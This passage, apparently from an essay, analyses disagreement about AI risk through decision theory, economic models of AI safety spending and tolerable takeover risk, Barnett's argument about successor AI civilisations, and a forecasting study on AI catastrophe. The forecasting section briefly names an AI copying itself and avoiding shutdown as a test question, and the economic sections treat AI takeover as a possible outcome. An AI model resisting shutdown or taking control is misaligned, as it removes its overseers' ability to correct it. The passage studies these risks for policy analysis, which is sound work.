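| B, before the test | 0.10 | 0.1 × 240 + 0.9 × 70 = 87 | 0.9 × 77.8 = 70 |
| A, after the test | 0.56 | 84.4 | 43.8 |
| B, after the test | 0.25 | 112.5 | 58.3 |

After the test, each of B's scores is 4/3 of A's, so they still rank the acts alike. They would do so after any evidence, provided they agree on how likely it was in each state. For example, both would switch to release after a result more than about 3.4 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it isn't.

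B's weights are hard to believe, though. They apply to everything, so B must think that a cure for malaria is worth nearly four times as much if alignment is hard as if it is easy. The difficulty of a technical problem is no reason to value the cure more. B might reply that more is at stake if alignment is hard, but A's utilities already include that difference, since releasing loses 80 points in that state and gains only 10 in the other.

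A more believable B would think losing control is three times as bad as A thinks it is, but otherwise share A's values. The two would then sometimes disagree about what to do. Suppose releasing early gained 30 points in the easy state instead of 10. A would still delay, because the expected loss from releasing early is 24 points (0.3 × 80) and the expected gain is only 21 (0.7 × 30). B would release, because the expected loss is also 24 points (0.1 × 240) but the expected gain is 27 (0.9 × 30).

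Different weights make more sense when the states differ in whether AI systems can be conscious. Suppose a rule would make humans 20 points worse off but prevent a harm to AI systems that A counts as 100 points if they are conscious and zero if they are not. A thinks the probability that they are conscious is 0.3. B thinks it is 0.1 but counts the harm as 300 points, perhaps because B thinks people owe more to beings they have created. Both therefore value the protection at 30 points and support the rule.

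New evidence can end this agreement. Suppose both learn something that is three times as likely if AI systems are conscious as if they are not. A then values the protection at about 56 and B at 75. At a cost of 60, both would have opposed the rule before the evidence, but only B would support it now. An observer could therefore learn something about their beliefs from how they respond. This inference works because the cost to humans is a constant prize, meaning it is the same whether or not AI systems are conscious.

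In a successor world without humans, no such prize would remain. If the successors could not feel anything, A and B might think that nothing there mattered. That world would then be a null event, so their choices between ways of shaping it would not show how likely they think that world is.

### When a decision requires the beliefs themselves

The original A and B could run the laboratory together without discovering their disagreement. To decide between delay and release, they need only the products of probability and utility, which are the same for A and B.

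Suppose a minister who asks A and B for advice shares A's utilities and has no opinion about alignment. The minister should delay if they adopt A's credence of 0.3, but release if they adopt B's credence of 0.1, because delay then scores 89 and release scores 90. B would therefore recommend delay while supplying a probability that, given the minister's values, favours release.

Pooling expert opinion also requires knowing the experts' actual credences. A's and B's credences average 0.2, but someone who assumed that A and B had the same utilities and inferred their credences from their choices would get 0.3 for each.

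Beliefs also matter to anyone who hopes to persuade by evidence. Someone with A's utilities and a credence of 0.05 that alignment is hard would release, but would switch to delay after seeing evidence that is about 2.4 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't. Another person might release because they would be as happy with AI in control as with the modest system that delay would bring. No evidence about the difficulty of alignment would change this person's mind, because for them releasing is at least as good as delaying whether or not alignment is hard.

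### Economic models with separate inputs

Economists who study AI risk usually put a probability and a utility into a model and calculate what to do, rather than inferring beliefs and values from choices about AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models a single extinction risk at the end of a decade. He values a life at about $10 million, based on the figures US agencies use for safety policy. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

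| Risk without spending | What counts as lost | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million per person | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.5% | $10 million per person | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | $5 million per person | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| 2% | $10 million per person | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 1% | $15 million per person | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| 1% | $10 million per person, plus one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

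The model has separate terms for the risk and the value of life, but the condition for the best level of spending contains only their product, so halving either one has the same effect on spending. If a government spent 8.3% of GDP, an observer could not tell from the budget whether it thought the danger was small or valued lives less.

The two officials described earlier also agreed on the product of probability and loss, but they valued a safety measure differently because it lowered the probability by a fixed 0.1. Jones assumes that spending removes a given share of the risk. A measure that removed a third of the risk would be worth 10 to both officials. People with the same product can therefore agree on a safety budget if they expect it to remove a given share of the risk, but may disagree if they expect it to lower the probability by a fixed number of percentage points.

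Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mainly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask instead how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, humanity either goes extinct at once, which has a utility of zero, or enjoys very fast growth for ever. The planner is indifferent when

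tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without takeover) / (welfare with takeover, if humans survive)

The tolerable risk depends on θ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. A θ of 1 is Bernoulli's rule. These results assume 30% growth after a takeover and a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year:

| θ | Worth of an extra dollar after consumption rises tenfold | Tolerable risk in the paper | Tolerable risk if life breaks even at $1,000 a year |
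|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 1/32 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour are in that range, though they warn that such estimates may not show how much extinction risk humanity should accept. In the model, beliefs about growth affect the tolerable risk more at some values of θ than at others. If θ is 1, raising expected growth from 5% to 40% raises the tolerable risk from 9% to 53%. If θ is 1.5, the same change raises the tolerable risk only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

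The paper's results depend on a less visible assumption about the level of consumption at which life would be no better than extinction. They imply that people now consume about 47,000 times this break-even level, so for someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level is one dollar a year. The last column of the table uses $1,000 instead, which raises the tolerable risk about thirtyfold when θ is 1.5. The break-even level describes how bad extinction is compared with being alive and poor, and no one can infer it from ordinary choices about saving or insurance.

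### Barnett's objection to the case for delay

The planner gives every future after human extinction a utility of zero, even one with a flourishing AI civilisation. If such a civilisation were worth half as much as human abundance, the tolerable risks in the table would double.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that the usual case for delaying AI relies on a similar, undefended assumption. The usual argument is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would only postpone that value, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But after an AI takeover, civilisation might continue without humans, and if the successors' lives could matter as much as ours, most of the future's value might survive. Barnett concludes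 that the usual case depends on a preference for the human species, which an impartial utilitarian should not have.

This dispute could continue even between people with identical credences. For example, two people might both think that a delay would lower the chance of AI replacing humanity from 10% to 5%. Both value a human future at 100 and count the delay itself as a loss of 1. One values a successor civilisation at 0, so the delay gains 0.05 × 100 − 1, or 4. The other values it at 90, so the delay gains 0.05 × 10 − 1, or −0.5. They would agree on whether to delay only if they both valued the successor civilisation on the same side of 80.

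How much someone values a successor civilisation may itself depend on their beliefs. One person might value it at 40 because they would count conscious AI systems fully but think there is only a 40% chance that the systems will be conscious. Another might reach the same figure because they are certain that the systems will be conscious but count their lives at 40% of ours. Research on consciousness could change the first person's valuation but not the second's. Barnett grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AI systems won't be conscious, or that misaligned AI would cause great suffering, but says that people rarely make these arguments explicitly.

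Some critics replied that Barnett had shifted the burden of proof, since the claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours also needs evidence. Barnett answered that such a civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, and recommended suspending judgement. A philosopher can do that, but someone who has to choose between delay and release cannot avoid treating the successors as worth more or less than the break-even value.

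Another critic argued that AI systems would probably not care about what humans care about, so their world would be worse by human standards. Future generations share our genes and much of our culture, which makes them more likely to value what we value. Barnett replied that people will shape AI systems through training data and methods, and asked why human standards should be decisive. He and the critic disagreed about both a question of fact, whether AI systems will share our values, and a question of value, whether it matters that they do.

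Barnett makes a separate argument about people alive now. If AI-driven medicine could save about 68 million people a year, a ten-year pause would leave 680 million people to die, or 8.3% of the world's population. A pause that cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would not make up for those deaths. One critic broadly agreed that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause must lower the risk by about one percentage point a year to be worthwhile, but expected a pause to lower it by more. Here they agreed about how to weigh the outcomes and disagreed about what a pause would do, so evidence could help settle the dispute.

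### What an adversarial collaboration found

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to try to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one held over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants were eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

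The institute removed most value judgements from the main question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion. The median sceptic's probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they had changed their estimates.

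Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The institute found moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from laziness or misunderstanding, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups'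 probabilities were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low well-being, over a thousand years. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

The institute also pointed to differences in worldview. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These differences concern how people form beliefs, which suggests that the groups really disagreed about the facts. But the institute asked mainly for probabilities, so the study could show little about how much the groups' values differed. The institute raises the possibility that motives influence beliefs, in which case a disagreement about facts could still stem from values.

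A large difference in credence need not lead to different policies. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Growiec and Prettner's planner gives a similar result if we treat the two groups' final forecasts as risks of immediate extinction. The planner would go ahead under either group's forecast if θ is 1, and under neither if θ is 2. It matters which group is right only when θ is 1.5, because the tolerable risk is then 0.28%, which lies between the forecasts of 0.12% and 20%.

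### Agreement for opposed reasons

Welfare economists often assume the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if all its members do. Mongin (2015) objects in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that people can prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. When differences in their beliefs offset differences in their values, Mongin calls their agreement spurious and argues that it gives society no reason to adopt the preference.

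Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight, but they can't both be right. If society gave each man an even chance of winning and averaged their utilities, the duel would be worth −2. Two laboratories that agree to race because each is confident of winning could be in the same position.

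Strategists A and B can also agree in this way. Suppose that delay would now cost 40 points of benefits in the easy state instead of 10, so that delaying is worth 60 there to A. Both strategists prefer release, but someone who averaged their credences and their utilities, treating the two scales as comparable, would choose delay:

| | Credence in "hard" | Score for delay | Score for release |
|---|---|---|---|
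| A | 0.3 | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 × 240 + 0.9 × 46.7 = 66 | 0.9 × 77.8 = 70 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 53.3 = 74.7 | 0.8 × 88.9 = 71.1 |

The average combines some of A's worry that alignment is hard with some of B's view that much more is at stake if it is. It is not obvious that society should follow this average. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that agreement should count if some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. The agreement to duel fails this test because no single probability gives both men a good enough chance of winning. A and B's agreement passes, since both would prefer release if they shared a credence of 0.1.

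Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle further, applying it only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. If all members of society are indifferent between two such options, society must be too. Earlier theorems had shown that the unrestricted principle generally rules out combining everyone's beliefs and tastes when people's beliefs differ. Under the restricted principle, society's probabilities must be a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted sum of their utilities.

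Even an agreed probability can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted principle can conflict with what everyone would prefer after sharing their private information. For example, two experts might both start with a credence of 0.1 that alignment is hard and move to 0.3 after seeing independent warnings. Their average is 0.3, but if they shared the warnings, both would move to about 0.62.

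The theorem also requires knowing what each person believes. It assumes that each person's utility is the same in every state, but B's is not. An observer who made that assumption would infer from B's choices that B's credence is 0.3, the same as A's. The two would then seem to agree about everything, and society would have every reason to release. If the observer knew that B's credence was 0.1, the agreement between A and B would look spurious, and averaging would favour delay.
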